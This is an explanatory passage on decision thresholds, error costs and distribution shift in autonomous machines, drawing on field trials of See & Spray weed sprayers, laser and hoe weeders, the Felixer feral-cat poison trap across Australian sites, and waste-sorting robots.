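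These formulas only make sense if someone follows up when the machine abstains. A sprayer that keeps its nozzle shut over a doubtful plant and records the position leaves that plant for a later visit. If nobody visits and the plant was a weed, abstaining does the farmer as much harm as missing the target.

Rava and Gang's method uses two thresholds and abstains on the cases between them. It chooses the thresholds that leave the fewest cases undecided while keeping both error rates under their limits. On the COMPAS data, both error rates were typically below 25%, but they count only the cases that the method decided. A supplier could achieve low error rates by having the machine decide only the easy cases, so a buyer should also ask how often it abstains.

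### What a sensitivity setting implies

John Deere's See & Spray gives farmers five "spray sensitivity" settings, which move the decision threshold. *Commercial sprayer efficiency for application success on targeted weeds* (Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, 2025) measured their effect in 2022 in corn, cotton and soybean fields across five US states. The team marked 7,971 weeds with numbered stakes and recorded each one's species, size and position. They then drove a test sprayer carrying blue-dyed herbicide over the weeds and checked each one for dye.

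The highest, medium and lowest settings corresponded to thresholds of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. If the scores were calibrated probabilities, each threshold t would be the right choice for a farmer whose cost ratio C_w/C_m was t/(1 − t). The last column of the table gives the team's estimates for pigweeds (Palmer amaranth and its relative waterhemp) 2.5 cm tall and wide, growing between soybean rows.

| Setting | Threshold | Implied cost of a wrong spray, in missed weeds | Small pigweeds sprayed |
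|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest | 0.4 | 0.67 | 91.1% |
| Medium | 0.7 | 2.3 | 73.3% |
| Lowest | 0.9 | 9 | 53.2% |

A farmer who chooses the lowest setting is therefore acting as if one wrong spray were as bad as nine missed weeds. On the highest setting, a wrong spray is treated as only two thirds as bad as a missed weed. John Deere may not have had these ratios in mind. The software scores individual pixels, and the trial did not test whether those scores are calibrated.

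The paper's headline figures cover a wider range. For median-sized plants, treatment success fell from 98.0% to 48.3% for pigweeds and from 99.6% to 84.4% for morningglories, whose broad leaves are easier to see from above. Avent and colleagues describe these as ranges across the sensitivity settings, but the upper figures match their statistical model's predictions for a threshold of zero, at which the machine sprays the whole field. At the highest sensitivity setting, the model predicts about 89% for pigweeds and 98% for morningglories.

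Small plants get low scores, so raising the threshold also changes which weeds the machine targets. The team suggests the lowest setting for jobs where a farmer wants to hit only large plants, such as volunteer crops, and says it is not meant for ordinary spraying. But the farmer sees only settings from "lowest" to "highest", not the thresholds behind them, which the company can change. Avent and colleagues propose letting the farmer enter a weed size instead, with the software choosing a threshold that gives at least a 90% chance of spraying a weed of that size. This would replace an unstated trade-off between wrong sprays and missed weeds with an explicit limit on misses.

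Three of the twelve authors worked for Blue River Technology, the John Deere subsidiary that developed the system, and the two companies paid for the research. The sprayer was a scaled-down test machine, and John Deere has updated the software since 2022, so current models may miss fewer weeds. The trial may also overstate the machine's accuracy, because its wide spray pattern sometimes wetted weeds that the camera had not detected, and the team counted those dyed weeds as successes. The team did not count how often the machine sprayed soil or crop needlessly, so the trial measures only missed weeds, one of the two errors that a threshold is supposed to balance.

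### Three seasons in Arkansas

In a longer experiment, *Weed population impacts using targeted herbicide applications with a precision sprayer*, Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues (2025) gave each of their soybean plots in Keiser, Arkansas, the same treatment for three years. They sprayed some plots completely and others with See & Spray on its highest or lowest setting. At harvest they counted the Palmer amaranth plants that had escaped and could produce seed. The figures are three-year averages.

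| Method | Escapes per hectare | Cost of spraying after the crop emerged, per hectare | Soybean yield, kg per hectare |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole plot | 268 | $227 | 4,220 |
| Highest setting | 343 | $141 | 4,350 |
| Lowest setting | 1,380 | $119 | 4,480 |

Switching from spraying everything to the highest setting saved $86 per hectare and allowed 75 more escapes, a saving of about $1.15 per extra weed. Switching from the highest setting to the lowest saved only another $22 and allowed 1,037 more escapes, a saving of about 2 cents per extra weed. At these costs, a farmer who estimates that each escaped pigweed does between 2 cents and $1.15 of harm would do best with the highest setting.

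Differences in yield complicate the comparison. Plots on the lowest setting produced more soybeans than fully sprayed ones. The team found this hard to explain, but one possible reason is that the crop spends energy breaking down herbicide. If the lowest setting really does yield 130 kg more than the highest, and soybeans sell for an assumed 40 cents a kilogram, the break-even value of an escape rises from 2 cents to about 7.

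The lowest setting looks much worse once the weeds' offspring are included. In plots sprayed at that setting, weed density at spraying time rose from 867 plants per hectare in the first year to 2,870 in the second and 11,300 in the third. The team also took soil from each plot before and after the experiment and counted the Palmer amaranth seedlings that grew from it in a greenhouse. The count rose by 2,246 per square metre under the lowest setting, against 1,077 under the highest and 783 under full spraying. Some seed probably moved between neighbouring plots, which would make the methods look more alike than they are.

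The growth in weed density works out to 262% a year. The university's news release, *Precision agriculture research measures effectiveness of See & Spray technology* (Lovett, 2025), gives 280% for pigweed alone. Either way, the number of weeds more than tripled every year. *Optimizing John Deere See & Spray*, the university's advice to farmers by Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, recommends using at least the "high" setting against pigweed and reserving the lowest for volunteer crops.

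### A cheap mistake favours a low threshold

Trials of ONE SMART SPRAY in Kansas and Illinois support the same conclusion. Barnhart and colleagues compared full spraying with three thresholds that the makers call Efficacy, Balanced and Savings. Efficacy is the most sensitive and should spray the most, but in the 2023 season it never cost significantly more in herbicide than the other two. In the Illinois cornfield, for example, the average cost per hectare was $129 for Efficacy, $158 for Balanced and $128 for Savings, against $188 for full spraying. Balanced cost the most of the three, which suggests that chance differences between plots were larger than any effect of the threshold.

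Weed control was usually as good with the Efficacy threshold as with full spraying. In Kansas soybeans in 2023, weeds covered 3.4% of the Efficacy plots and 1.8% of the fully sprayed ones, not a significant difference. The other two thresholds left slightly more weeds. Barnhart and colleagues therefore recommend Efficacy. Their cost figures include only herbicides and additives, and cover one season because a decoding error destroyed the 2022 data. BASF, which co-owns the system, helped pay for the study, and one of its employees ran the Illinois trial.

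The recommendation depends on how well the crop tolerates the herbicide. In the Arkansas trial, spraying a whole plot cost about 1 cent per square metre per pass, including labour and machinery, so a wrong spray that wets one square metre and does the soybeans no harm costs about 1 cent. The 0.9 threshold would then make sense only if a missed weed cost about a tenth of a cent, far below even the 2 cents at which the lowest setting breaks even. A weed missed early costs less than one that survives until harvest, because a later pass may still kill it, but probably not that much less.

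John Deere's fee for See & Spray also gives farmers a small reason, unrelated to weeds, to choose a lower threshold. The company charges for the land that the system leaves unsprayed, at $12.36 per hectare in the Arkansas study, so every hectare sprayed by mistake saves the farmer that fee, offsetting roughly an eighth of the herbicide cost. In Sprayers 101's *Green-on-Green in Ontario*, a contractor sprayed about a quarter of a 125-acre cornfield for C$631 less than full spraying would have cost. At C$6 per unsprayed acre, the fee came to about C$557, almost as much as the saving.

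### The actuator sets the cost

The Arkansas team's herbicides included glyphosate, which its soybeans were bred to survive. The Dutch potato robot also sprayed glyphosate, but its beets had no such protection, so every beet it hit by mistake counted as dead. Half of those beets stood close to a potato, and the experts who counted them attributed these losses to the width of the spray, which changing the threshold would not have narrowed.

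A laser or a mechanical hoe can kill any crop. Suppose a missed weed costs 2 cents whichever tool is used. If wrongly spraying a herbicide the crop tolerates costs 1 cent, the machine should spray when the probability that the plant is a weed is above 0.33. If a laser would destroy a crop plant worth 10 cents, it should fire only above 0.83, even if the camera, the software and the weed are identical. A developer who moves a detector from a sprayer to a laser and keeps the old threshold has therefore changed the target definition, even though its wording is the same.

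Such machines can still do little damage to the crop. Researchers from Rutgers and Cornell have tested a laser weeder in vegetables since 2024, and Rutgers (2026) summarises the results. The laser reduced weed weight by more than 97% compared with untreated plots. It injured about 1% of the pea crop and 2–3% of the spinach and beet crops. The spinach often grew larger than in plots treated with herbicide because some of the herbicides stunted it, so approved products can harm a crop too.

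*Comparing a camera-AI-controlled inter- and intrarow weeding system* (2025) describes a hoe that used AI to weed between the plants in a row as well as between rows. It removed nearly 90% of the weeds within the row in at least one comparison, but damaged 25% of the crop. A simpler camera-guided hoe removed more than 75% of the weeds. If losing a crop plant costs much more than leaving a weed, the simpler hoe may be the better choice, provided it damages far fewer plants.

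### Costs that come later or fall on others

Most of the cost of a missed pigweed comes after the harvest. York, in *Not the Time to Let Up on Palmer*, writes that one Palmer amaranth plant in cotton commonly produces half a million seeds. According to University of Illinois Extension (2014), when Norsworthy, Griffith and colleagues studied how far such seeds spread, in *In-Field Movement of Glyphosate-Resistant Palmer Amaranth* (2014), they placed 20,000 seeds in a single square metre of each test field, and in less than two years the weed had colonised whole fields of 0.53 to 0.77 hectares. C_m should therefore include all the damage that a single escape can lead to, with whatever discount the farmer applies to future losses.

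Missing a plant early also makes it harder to kill. Palmer amaranth can grow 29 cm in a week, and glufosinate, one of the main herbicides in the Arkansas trial, works poorly on weeds taller than about 8 cm. Soybean farmers must wait at least five days before spraying glufosinate again, and usually wait two weeks. A weed that the sprayer misses at 2.5 cm may be too tall for glufosinate to work well by the next pass.

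Resistance may be the largest delayed cost. York estimates that glyphosate-resistant Palmer amaranth added about $74 to $161 per hectare ($30 to $65 per acre) to growers' herbicide costs, before any hand weeding. The lowest See & Spray setting saved $22 per hectare a year over the highest, so one year of those extra costs would cancel between three and seven years of savings. The Arkansas trial did not measure resistance, so nobody yet knows how much sooner the lowest setting would bring it on. But more surviving weeds give resistant plants more chances to appear, and researchers have already found a weed population in Arkansas that resists seven kinds of herbicide.

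Some of this cost falls on people who had no part in choosing the setting. Seeds spread to neighbouring land, and when a herbicide stops working, every farmer in the area loses it. Suppose a wrong spray and a missed weed each cost the farmer 1 cent, and each missed weed also costs the neighbours 3 cents. The best threshold is then 0.5 for the farmer but 0.2 for the whole area. Lovett quotes an estimate that misuse of the machine could cost Arkansas producers more than $60 million a year, at $20 an acre. That would mean an extra round of spraying on three million acres, so the figure is an upper range for widespread misuse rather than a forecast.

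Wrong sprays also affect more than the farmer, since herbicide can harm wild plants and drift off the field. The US Environmental Protection Agency gives farmers credit for spraying less land when they use certain herbicides near endangered species. In the Arkansas trial, the highest and lowest settings both reduced the sprayed area enough to earn the same two points of credit, so those rules would have given the farmer no reason to accept the extra escapes.

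### Harms without a price

Some weed scientists reject balancing costs for Palmer amaranth. Norsworthy and colleagues wrote that "a single escape is way too many to allow for this species". CropLife's article *Study* explains that the usual economic threshold, which compares dollars spent with dollars returned, takes too little account of buried seed and resistance. This is a good objection to a price that omits them, but a higher price on each escape would answer it. A farmer also can't meet a limit of zero, since even the plots that the Arkansas team sprayed completely had 268 escapes per hectare.

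A deeper objection applies to harms that people think nobody should trade for a benefit. Suppose the owners of a laser weeder decide that injuring a person is a million times as bad as missing a weed. The formula then lets the laser fire if the chance that the object is a person is below about one in a million. If a new plant disease makes missing a weed ten times as bad, the acceptable chance of hitting a person rises to about one in 100,000, although the person in the field matters no less than before. A constraint against injuring people would not loosen as weeds became more harmful. Moyes's objection to weapons that target people is a constraint of this kind, because no error rate would satisfy it. The law of war contains both kinds of rule, since it forbids attacks directed at civilians but weighs incidental harm to them against military advantage.

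Those who favor giving harm to a person a finite weight reply that a detector can never completely rule out a person, so a machine with a literal limit of zero risk to people would never act. They argue that anyone who switches on a weeding machine has accepted some risk in order to kill weeds, and that it is more honest to state the weight given to that risk than to hide it.

The reply is right that someone has to choose a number, but it doesn't have to be a price. The owners can cap the risk to people at one in a million and leave it there when weeds become more expensive. They can also reduce the risk without relying on the weed detector, for example by fencing the field or cutting power to the laser whenever someone comes near. A cap also suits cases where the people at risk gain nothing from the machine, because total benefits can exceed total costs even when all the harm falls on them.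 For beet plants and herbicide, a price works well enough, since the same farmer pays for both errors.

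## Why can a definition that works in one place fail in another?

A threshold or cap is based on error rates measured in a particular place. The same machine with the same settings may make many more mistakes elsewhere, because the animals, plants, light or ground are different. The best-documented case is the Felixer, the Australian trap for feral cats. Researchers have tested it in deserts, forests and mountains and on islands. In some of those places it almost never targeted the wrong animal, but in one it targeted an endangered species in nearly a quarter of passes.

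### Four beams and a cat

Feral cats have contributed to most of Australia's mammal extinctions since European settlement. They prefer live prey, so they often ignore poisoned bait. The Felixer, a solar-powered box that stands beside a track, works even if a cat isn't hungry. When one walks past, the box fires a dose of the poison 1080 onto the cat's flank. The cat licks the poison off its fur and usually dies within hours.

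Early Felixers took photographs, but only so that people could check afterwards what had passed. The decision to fire depended on four laser rangefinders, each of which measures the distance to whatever crosses its beam. Read, Bowden and colleagues (2019), in *Target Specificity of the Felixer Grooming "Trap"*, explain the rule behind these beams, and Rickards, Read and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?*, describe much the same rule in the traps they used in 2020. An animal counts as a target only if it meets every condition:

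- It breaks two "activation" beams at the same time. They are 23 cm above the ground, so small animals pass underneath, and only a body longer than about 25 cm can break both.
- Both beams measure about the same distance, to within 30 cm. This rules out animals that walk steeply towards or away from the trap, which the gel might not hit side-on.
- It leaves a top beam, at 46 cm, unbroken. After anything breaks that beam, the trap holds its fire for about a minute in case a tall animal crouches.
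- It blocks a bottom beam for no longer than a walking cat's legs would. A cat's belly is more than 6 cm off the ground, so only its legs interrupt the beam. Wombats, possums and koalas have shorter legs, and their bodies should block it.
- It moves from one activation beam to the other at a cat's pace. Most cats and foxes take between 0.25 and 0.6 seconds.

This rule does not use fur, ears or colour. It also cannot distinguish a feral cat from a pet, so Read and colleagues kept their traps at least 5 km from any home.

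In tests at five sites in South Australia, the traps classed 54 of 66 passing cats as targets, along with all five foxes and none of the 269 people. Six of the missed cats had walked past at too sharp an angle. The traps also classed 11 of 62 poultry, 21 of 218 tammar wallabies, 8 of 189 kangaroos and 2 of 25 dogs as targets. One of the dogs was a pug with roughly a cat's proportions, and the other was a larger dog that had crouched below the top beam. In each case the animal or its posture met the rule's conditions, so these errors were mostly faults in the profile.

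### Thirty months in the desert

*Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* (Pedler, Read and colleagues, 2024) reports the longest trial. It ran for 30 months among the dunes of the Strzelecki Desert in Sturt National Park, with up to nine traps loaded with poison. The traps recorded an animal or object moving past 17,425 times. They fired on 292 of 1,144 passing cats and one of four foxes, and fired wrongly 11 times, a specificity of 99.93%.

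Nine of the 11 firings were at kangaroos. A hopping kangaroo is too tall and fast to match the profile, but these were moving slowly on all fours, with their bodies across both activation beams. Another firing hit a tumbleweed that rolled past in a dust storm. The last hit a greater bilby, a long-eared marsupial about the size of a rabbit, at a spot where staff had changed the ground level by dragging the track smooth to look for cat prints.

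The traps had a "conservative" setting with strict criteria and a looser "standard" one. On the conservative setting they fired in 4 of 979 kangaroo passes (0.41%), and on the standard setting in 5 of 222 (2.25%). The standard setting also roughly doubled the share of cats the traps fired on, from 20–23% to 40–43%. Park authorities allowed only the conservative setting for the first two years.

*Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats* (Moseby, McGregor and Read, 2020) reports even better results from an earlier trial, which ran 20 traps for six weeks in a fenced desert paddock. The traps fired on 33 of 43 passing cats and on none of 1,024 other passers-by, which were bettongs (small hopping marsupials), bilbies, birds, lizards, people and vehicles. That list does not include kangaroos, which drew most of the wrong firings in Sturt.

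A specificity figure is an average over whatever happened to pass. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the shares of non-target passes that belong to each species, and f₁, f₂ and so on the shares of those passes in which the machine wrongly acts. The overall false positive rate is then

f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

In Sturt, small rodents, which cannot reach a beam 23 cm off the ground, made 5,519 of the passes. Kangaroos made only about 7% of the non-target passes, and the traps fired in about 0.75% of those, which contributes 0.055 percentage points to f. Nearly all the other non-target animals contributed nothing. The 99.93% therefore depends on both the trap and the wildlife of that desert.

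### Devils and quolls

Tasmania has different wildlife. Rickards and colleagues ran the trap there without force, at nine field sites and two wildlife sanctuaries, and added records from one reserve in New South Wales. They were especially worried about quolls, spotted marsupial carnivores that resemble cats in size and shape. The traps classed only one of 507 passes by spotted-tailed quolls as a target, and none of 154 by eastern quolls. But they classed 23.1% of 528 passes by Tasmanian devils as targets. Devils are stocky black marsupials that few people would mistake for cats, and they are endangered because of a contagious facial cancer.

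The beam layout explains quite well why the machine could tell quolls from cats. A spotted-tailed quoll weighs about as much as a cat but has relatively short legs, so its body probably blocks the bottom beam for too long. An eastern quoll is smaller and would probably break only one of the activation beams. Quolls also tend to bound, and the photographs mostly showed them with their front and back legs bunched together or stretched apart in mid-air, while the cats were usually walking. Devils are closer to cats in size, build and gait. A person could tell a devil from a cat by its colour and heavy head, but a rangefinder doesn't measure either. Predicting which animals a machine will confuse therefore requires comparing them by what its sensors measure.

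The contrast with the desert is partly due to the settings, since the Tasmanian traps were nearly always on an "aggressive" one. That can't be the whole explanation, because the quolls passed the same traps on the same setting. Some of the devils were captive, which may also have affected how they moved. As a rough illustration, suppose devils had made the 1,200 or so kangaroo passes in Sturt and the traps had fired on 23.1% of them. Specificity would have fallen only from 99.93% to 98.3%, but precision would have fallen from 96% to 51%, so about half of all shots would have hit the wrong animal.

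The conservative setting would not necessarily solve the problem. Robley, Woodford and colleagues (2022), in *Factors affecting the use of feral cat control tools*, used it at four sites in Victoria, again without force. The traps wrongly targeted animals 52 times, and 47 of those cases were European hares on the Bogong High Plains, an alpine area. Hares are similar to cats in size and shape, and the traps targeted them in nearly a quarter of all hare passes. Hares are an introduced species in Australia, so the harm to conservation would have been small, but the strictest setting had failed to separate them from cats.

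In the jarrah forests of Western Australia, however, the setting made a clear difference. *Felixer™ Grooming Traps For Mesoscale Feral Cat Control*, by Chambers, Wayne and colleagues, gives separate counts for the woylie, a small bettong. Read and colleagues had photographed a woylie walking underneath both activation beams, and their traps had classed none of four woylie passes as targets. The jarrah forest study recorded far more passes, and some woylies did match the looser profile.

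| Animal | Place | Setting | Passes | Classed as targets |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Kangaroos | Sturt desert | Conservative | 979 | 0.41% |
| Kangaroos | Sturt desert | Standard | 222 | 2.25% |
| Spotted-tailed quoll | Tasmania and New South Wales | Mostly aggressive | 507 | 0.2% |
| Tasmanian devil | Tasmania | Mostly aggressive | 528 | 23.1% |
| European hare | Victoria | Conservative | 197 | 23.9% |
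| Woylie | Jarrah forest | Conservative | 933 | 0% |
| Woylie | Jarrah forest | Standard | 1,025 | 1.4% |

John Read, who heads the company that develops the Felixer, co-wrote the South Australian, Sturt and Tasmanian studies. That is a reason for some caution about the favourable results, though one of the least favourable results comes from the Tasmanian study.

### A camera instead of a rule

*The bush turkey among the cats* (Reardon-Smith, 2025), an anthropologist's account of rangers at work, explains that the Felixer was designed for dry country and then moved to places such as Kangaroo Island and the rainforests of Queensland. Users there found that it had fired on bush turkeys, wallabies, lambs and koalas, although the designers had included the bottom beam partly to exclude koalas. After these misfirings, newer Felixers added a camera and a neural network that learned to recognise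 cats from pictures.

In Sturt, the camera model made no wrong firings in 601 trap-nights (a trap-night is one trap running for one night). This is encouraging, but luck could easily explain it, because the older models averaged only about one wrong firing in 430 trap-nights. The camera model fired on 43.9% of 123 passing cats, little better than the older traps on their standard setting. According to Robley and colleagues, the manufacturer had said the camera would raise this rate from about 45% to about 75%. Pedler and colleagues used the first version of the recognition software and expect retraining to improve it.

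There is little later evidence on wrong firings. Western Australian scientists ran camera models in the state's south-western forests for just over a year across 2025 and 2026. Page reports in *Deploying AI in the war against feral cats* that cat activity fell and that the scientists are still analysing the data, but gives no error rates. The Australian Wildlife Conservancy (AWC), which helped develop the camera, puts its non-target rate at "almost zero" but does not publish the underlying counts.

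A camera can detect differences in colour and head shape that the beams miss, so it has a much better chance of sparing a devil. But its failures are harder to predict. With the beams, a biologist could measure an animal's legs and stride and guess fairly well whether it would match the profile. A neural network has no explicit list of conditions to check, so the only practical way to learn how it treats an unfamiliar animal is to test it on one.

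### Five things that can change

Distribution shift covers several different changes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

| What changes | Cat trap | Weeding machine |
|---|---|---|
| The species present | Devils in Tasmania, hares in the Alps | Barley among sugar beet |
| How a known species looks or moves | A dingo pup, much shorter than its parents | Pigweed seedlings, which score lower than larger plants |
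| The base rate | One cat left in a fenced reserve | A nearly clean field |
| The surroundings | A rock, a slope or a dust storm | Standing stubble, or sunlight brighter than a greenhouse |
| The sensor or software | An upgrade that tightens the rule | An update that moves the threshold behind a setting |

A new species adds a term to the sum for f, and nobody knows its size until the machine encounters the animal. A change in appearance alters a term that people thought they had already measured. *Feral cat management tool*, a guide for Australian users, forbids using poison where protected dingoes are raising pups. In Sturt the traps fired on none of 52 passing dingoes, but this may not hold for animals small enough to pass beneath the top beam.

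When targets become rarer, precision falls even if the error rates stay the same. Pedler and colleagues twice moved traps into a fenced reserve after a single cat had got in. Over the two deployments the traps recorded 1,901 events, of which only seven were cat passes. They fired twice, once at the cat, on its seventh pass, and once at a bilby, a species the reserve exists to protect. Half the shots therefore hit the wrong species, although specificity was 99.95%, slightly better than in the trial as a whole. Precision will fall in this way wherever a trap succeeds, because each cat it kills makes the next animal to pass less likely to be a cat.

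Changes in the surroundings can make a trap mistake other animals for its targets or miss the targets themselves. At one of Read and colleagues' sites, an uncleared rock blocked the bottom beam, so the beam could no longer rule out wallabies, and most of the study's wallaby errors came from that site. At another site, the bottom beam hit sloping ground, and the trap ignored five cats. Robley and colleagues levelled their sites with gravel, but heavy rain washed some of it away and left the beams misaligned. In the rainforest, Reardon-Smith watched a ranger scrape the soil flat with a shovel, fit a larger solar panel because the light was dim, and stand the trap on artificial grass to keep mud off the sensors. Level ground is as much a part of the target profile as the height of the beams, although the software doesn't include it.

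The software also changes. The manufacturer upgraded it 11 times during the Sturt trial. In earlier studies the traps had fired on, or would have fired on, between 47% and 82% of passing cats, compared with 20–23% on the conservative setting in Sturt. Pedler and colleagues think the main reason may be later software changes that tightened the rule for firing. If so, the earlier results describe a version of the trap that is no longer sold, even though it had the same name and the same four beams.

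In weeding trials, several of these changes usually happen together, so it is hard to tell which one reduced accuracy. When the Nebraska robot went from greenhouse photographs to a field, the light, soil, background and plants all changed. To separate these causes, the team could have photographed the same potted greenhouse plants outside in sunlight, then photographed field plants under a shade that reproduced the greenhouse light. If accuracy fell at the first step, the light would be the cause, and a hood with lamps would help more than new training pictures.

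Only a change in the base rate has a simple mathematical correction, which Elkan proved. The correction fails when devils join the non-targets, because the non-targets as a group then look different.

### The price of an error moves too

The same mistakes by a machine would do different amounts of harm in different places. The poison 1080 occurs in native Australian plants, and animals that evolved alongside them tolerate it better than cats and foxes do. Toxicologists compare species' tolerance using the LD50, the dose that kills half the animals that receive it. According to Chambers and colleagues, a western grey kangaroo would have to swallow about 238 doses of 1080 gel within a day to receive a lethal amount.

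Rickards and colleagues give an LD50 of 0.29 mg per kilogram for the eastern grey kangaroo. One cartridge holds 8 mg, which is the LD50 for a 27 kg animal. The two kangaroos look alike and could easily set off the same beams, but a wrong firing could kill an eastern grey while being almost harmless to the other. Kangaroos groom less than cats, so an eastern grey might swallow little of the gel, but the researchers recommend further study of how much non-target animals lick off.

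By the same calculation, one cartridge would probably not kill a devil. The LD50 for devils is 4.2 mg per kilogram, so even a young devil of 2.5 kg, about the smallest that lives independently, would need 10.5 mg to reach it, which is more than one cartridge holds. Repeated hits could still kill it, and a smaller dose can cause seizures or make an animal easy prey for dogs. A threshold that balanced the two errors well in Western Australia would therefore need recalculating in the east, even if the trap's error rates were the same there.

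### Trying the machine at the new site

The most direct precaution is a trial without force at every new site. *Feral cat management tool* requires the trial to last at least two weeks and forbids the use of poison if the trap misidentifies more than 0.5% of off-target animals, a tenth of the 5% limit that Moseby and colleagues set for their own trial. Researchers in Tasmania and Victoria used such trials to find out about the devils and hares without poisoning any.

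A short trial can miss animals that seldom pass. The traps in Sturt recorded a dingo about once in 89 trap-nights, so one trap running for two weeks would most likely have photographed none. A short trial would also miss animals that arrive in another season and young that are not yet born. Running several traps for longer helps, and Reardon-Smith reports that users of the camera model generally spend several months on the trial.

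Whether a site passes can also depend on how errors are counted. Suppose a trial records 10,000 passes by mice and 40 by devils, and the trap wrongly targets nine of the devils. If the surveyors pool all the animals, the error rate is 0.09% and the site passes easily, but the rate for devils alone is 22.5%, which fails. A separate limit for each protected class would catch this, provided that enough animals of each species went past the trap to give a meaningful rate.

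Success at one site is also weak evidence that the trap will work at sites nearby. Natural Resources Kangaroo Island's *Successful toxic trial of grooming traps complete* reports that, on a single farm of 12 square kilometres on the island, traps loaded with poison fired on 13 of 20 cats and ignored other animals in more than 1,300 encounters. Yet Reardon-Smith lists the island among the places where moving the trap out of the desert led to trouble. A trial before use also cannot detect later changes, such as gravel washing away a month after rangers arm the trap.

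### Teaching it the local animals

A machine that learns from pictures can be trained on pictures of the species it will meet. *Improving Felixer cat control technology for use in Tasmanian Devil habitat* describes a project by Cradle Coast Authority, a regional body in northern Tasmania, that trains the camera model to recognise devils as non-targets. The project is due to run from 2024 to 2026, and the Authority has not yet published error rates. According to the project page, the trap cannot currently be used on mainland Tasmania.

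Experience with related software suggests that local training helps. A team that surveys Tasmanian wildlife with ordinary camera traps found a general-purpose classifier unsuitable and switched in 2025 to one that the University of Tasmania had trained on 2.5 million images. thequoin's *Building an AI workflow for camera trap surveys* reports that the new classifier has worked well. It adds that such classifiers do best with widespread, abundant and visible species and are more likely to make errors with rare or secretive ones. Rare species are often the ones that a cat trap must not hit, and they are the hardest to photograph in large numbers.

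Local training covers only the places and conditions in the pictures. A model that has learned to spare adult devils may not have seen many juveniles, and one trained in dry forest may do worse in wet forest, so training has to start again in each new place. A national parks employee told Reardon-Smith that "everyone wants the output, but no one wants to train the algorithm". Farmers would have the same problem if every field needed its own labelled photographs. That is part of the appeal of adjusting a weeding machine from two or three pictures, although using so few leaves the intended target ambiguous.

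### Recognising the unfamiliar

Instead of preparing for every species, developers can try to make the machine notice when something is unlike anything in its training and then abstain. A classifier's ordinary score is not designed for this. Many classifiers produce a raw number z for each class and convert these into shares that add up to one:

share of class i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

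Suppose a network gives a seedling of a species absent from its training data raw scores of 4 for "weed", 1 for "crop" and 0 for "neither". The seedling's share for "weed" is 94%, well above most thresholds. That figure means only that the seedling fits "weed" much better than the other two classes, and it may fit all three badly.

A separate check can measure how poorly a new image matches the training examples. Before its last step, the network describes each image by a long list of numbers, and similar images have similar lists. The developer computes the distance from the new image's list to those of the nearest training examples and has the machine abstain if that distance exceeds a limit. If the limit were set so that 95% of familiar images met it, the machine would unnecessarily refuse the other 5%. If those refusals were spread evenly, a trap that used to fire on 44% of cats would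 fire on about 42%. Nobody can calculate in advance how many unfamiliar animals the check would screen out, because that depends on which animals turn up.

The check can only use what the sensor measures. A devil that satisfies the Felixer's original rule has produced the same pattern of broken beams as a cat, so a check based on the trap's four beams would not flag it as unfamiliar. The check would be much more likely to flag the devil if it used the camera image. It would also stop the trap from firing when mud covers the lens, because every picture would then look unfamiliar.

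However, an unfamiliar image isn't necessarily dangerous to act on. New soil or an odd shadow may make a field of ordinary weeds look unfamiliar, and the machine would then abstain all day. A familiar image can also show the wrong target. Volunteer maize looks like sown maize, and a drop in the base rate doesn't change any individual image. Adding an "unknown" class to the training, as with the Tasmanian classifier, doesn't remove these limits, because the network learns that class from examples too, and the next unknown animal may not resemble any of them.

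### Keeping the machine where it works

If nobody can make the definition work in a place, people can keep the machine away. Rangers on Birriliburu country in Western Australia tested Felixers without poison at the town of Wiluna. *Using Felixers on Birriliburu* (Birriliburu Rangers, 2023) warns that "little tjarntu", apparently small dogs, would be targets near town, and notes that Birriliburu itself is far from any town. That distance keeps the machines away from small dogs, which their beams and software could not rule out as targets.

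Tasmania has followed a similar policy. Rickards and colleagues suggested using the trap in places without devils, such as offshore islands, and Three Hummock Island became the first place in the state to do so, according to Tasmanian Times' *Cats Zapped on Bass Strait Islands* (2023). People there had first run five traps without force. Four more were due to start operating on King Island in April 2024. Rickards and colleagues were less hopeful about limiting the trap to certain months. Avoiding the months when young devils leave their mothers would once have been fairly simple, but since the cancer arrived, females have bred younger and often later in the year, so small devils are now present for much more of the year.

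A boundary on a map works only if the animals and the poison stay on the right side of it. Cats twice got over the fence of the reserve in Sturt, and a protected animal can also wander into a trapping area. The collared cats that the Sturt traps killed walked between 230 and 700 metres before they died, and others may have gone as far as 1.3 km. A trap just outside a town could therefore leave a poisoned carcass in the town, where a dog might eat it, even if the trap had fired only at feral cats.

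Restricting where a machine operates also means losing its benefits in the places left out. Cradle Coast Authority lists the eastern quoll among the threatened species whose whole range the trap might one day cover. The Tasmanian trial suggests that quolls could live quite safely beside the trap, but where they share the forest with devils, the restriction keeps the trap out and leaves the quolls living with cats.

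## How do sorting machines choose what to grab, and what keeps people out of reach?

The owner of a sorting plant can build the site around the machine, whereas a ranger has to accept the wildlife and the ground at each trapping site. Waste usually reaches the sensor on a belt, under constant lighting. *First Lessons Learned of an Artificial Intelligence Robotic System* (2025) describes work towards an excavator that sorts bulky waste by itself and has to pick it from a heap. The paper lists what belt sorters can rely on instead: separated items, a short and known distance to the sensor, and almost constant conditions.

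### From the belt to the bin

Industrial sorters use near-infrared and visible-light spectroscopy along with electromagnetic induction, according to *Learning from waste* (2026), a study of waste sorting in Ghana. A spectrometer measures how strongly an object reflects each wavelength of light. Different plastics absorb different wavelengths, so a spectrometer can distinguish two clear bottles that look identical to a person. An induction coil detects metal. Cameras add colour and shape, and a neural network can combine these to recognise objects such as circuit boards.

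Near-infrared sorters work poorly on black plastics, as *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) notes, because the pigment absorbs most of the light. A black tray will probably stay on the belt wherever the threshold is set, even if it is made of the plastic the plant is sorting for.

After the software classifies an object, the machine has to hit it while it is moving. The belt in *A.R.I.S* (2026), an experimental sorter for electronic waste, runs at 1.3 metres a second. If the actuator stood half a metre past the camera, the computer would have 0.38 seconds to classify each object and act on it. A timing error of 20 milliseconds would put the actuator 2.6 cm off target.

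Many sorters push the chosen item into a bin with a burst of compressed air. The burst moves whatever lies in front of the nozzle, so a sorter can identify a bottle correctly and still blow a nearby wrapper into the same bin. Overlapping items also confuse the sensor, as *AI Based Waste classifier with Thermo-Rapid Composting* (2021) notes. Other sorters use robot arms, often with suction grippers. *Robotic Waste Sorter with Agile Manipulation and Quickly Trainable Detector* (2021) describes an arm that saves time by pushing items off the belt instead of lifting them.

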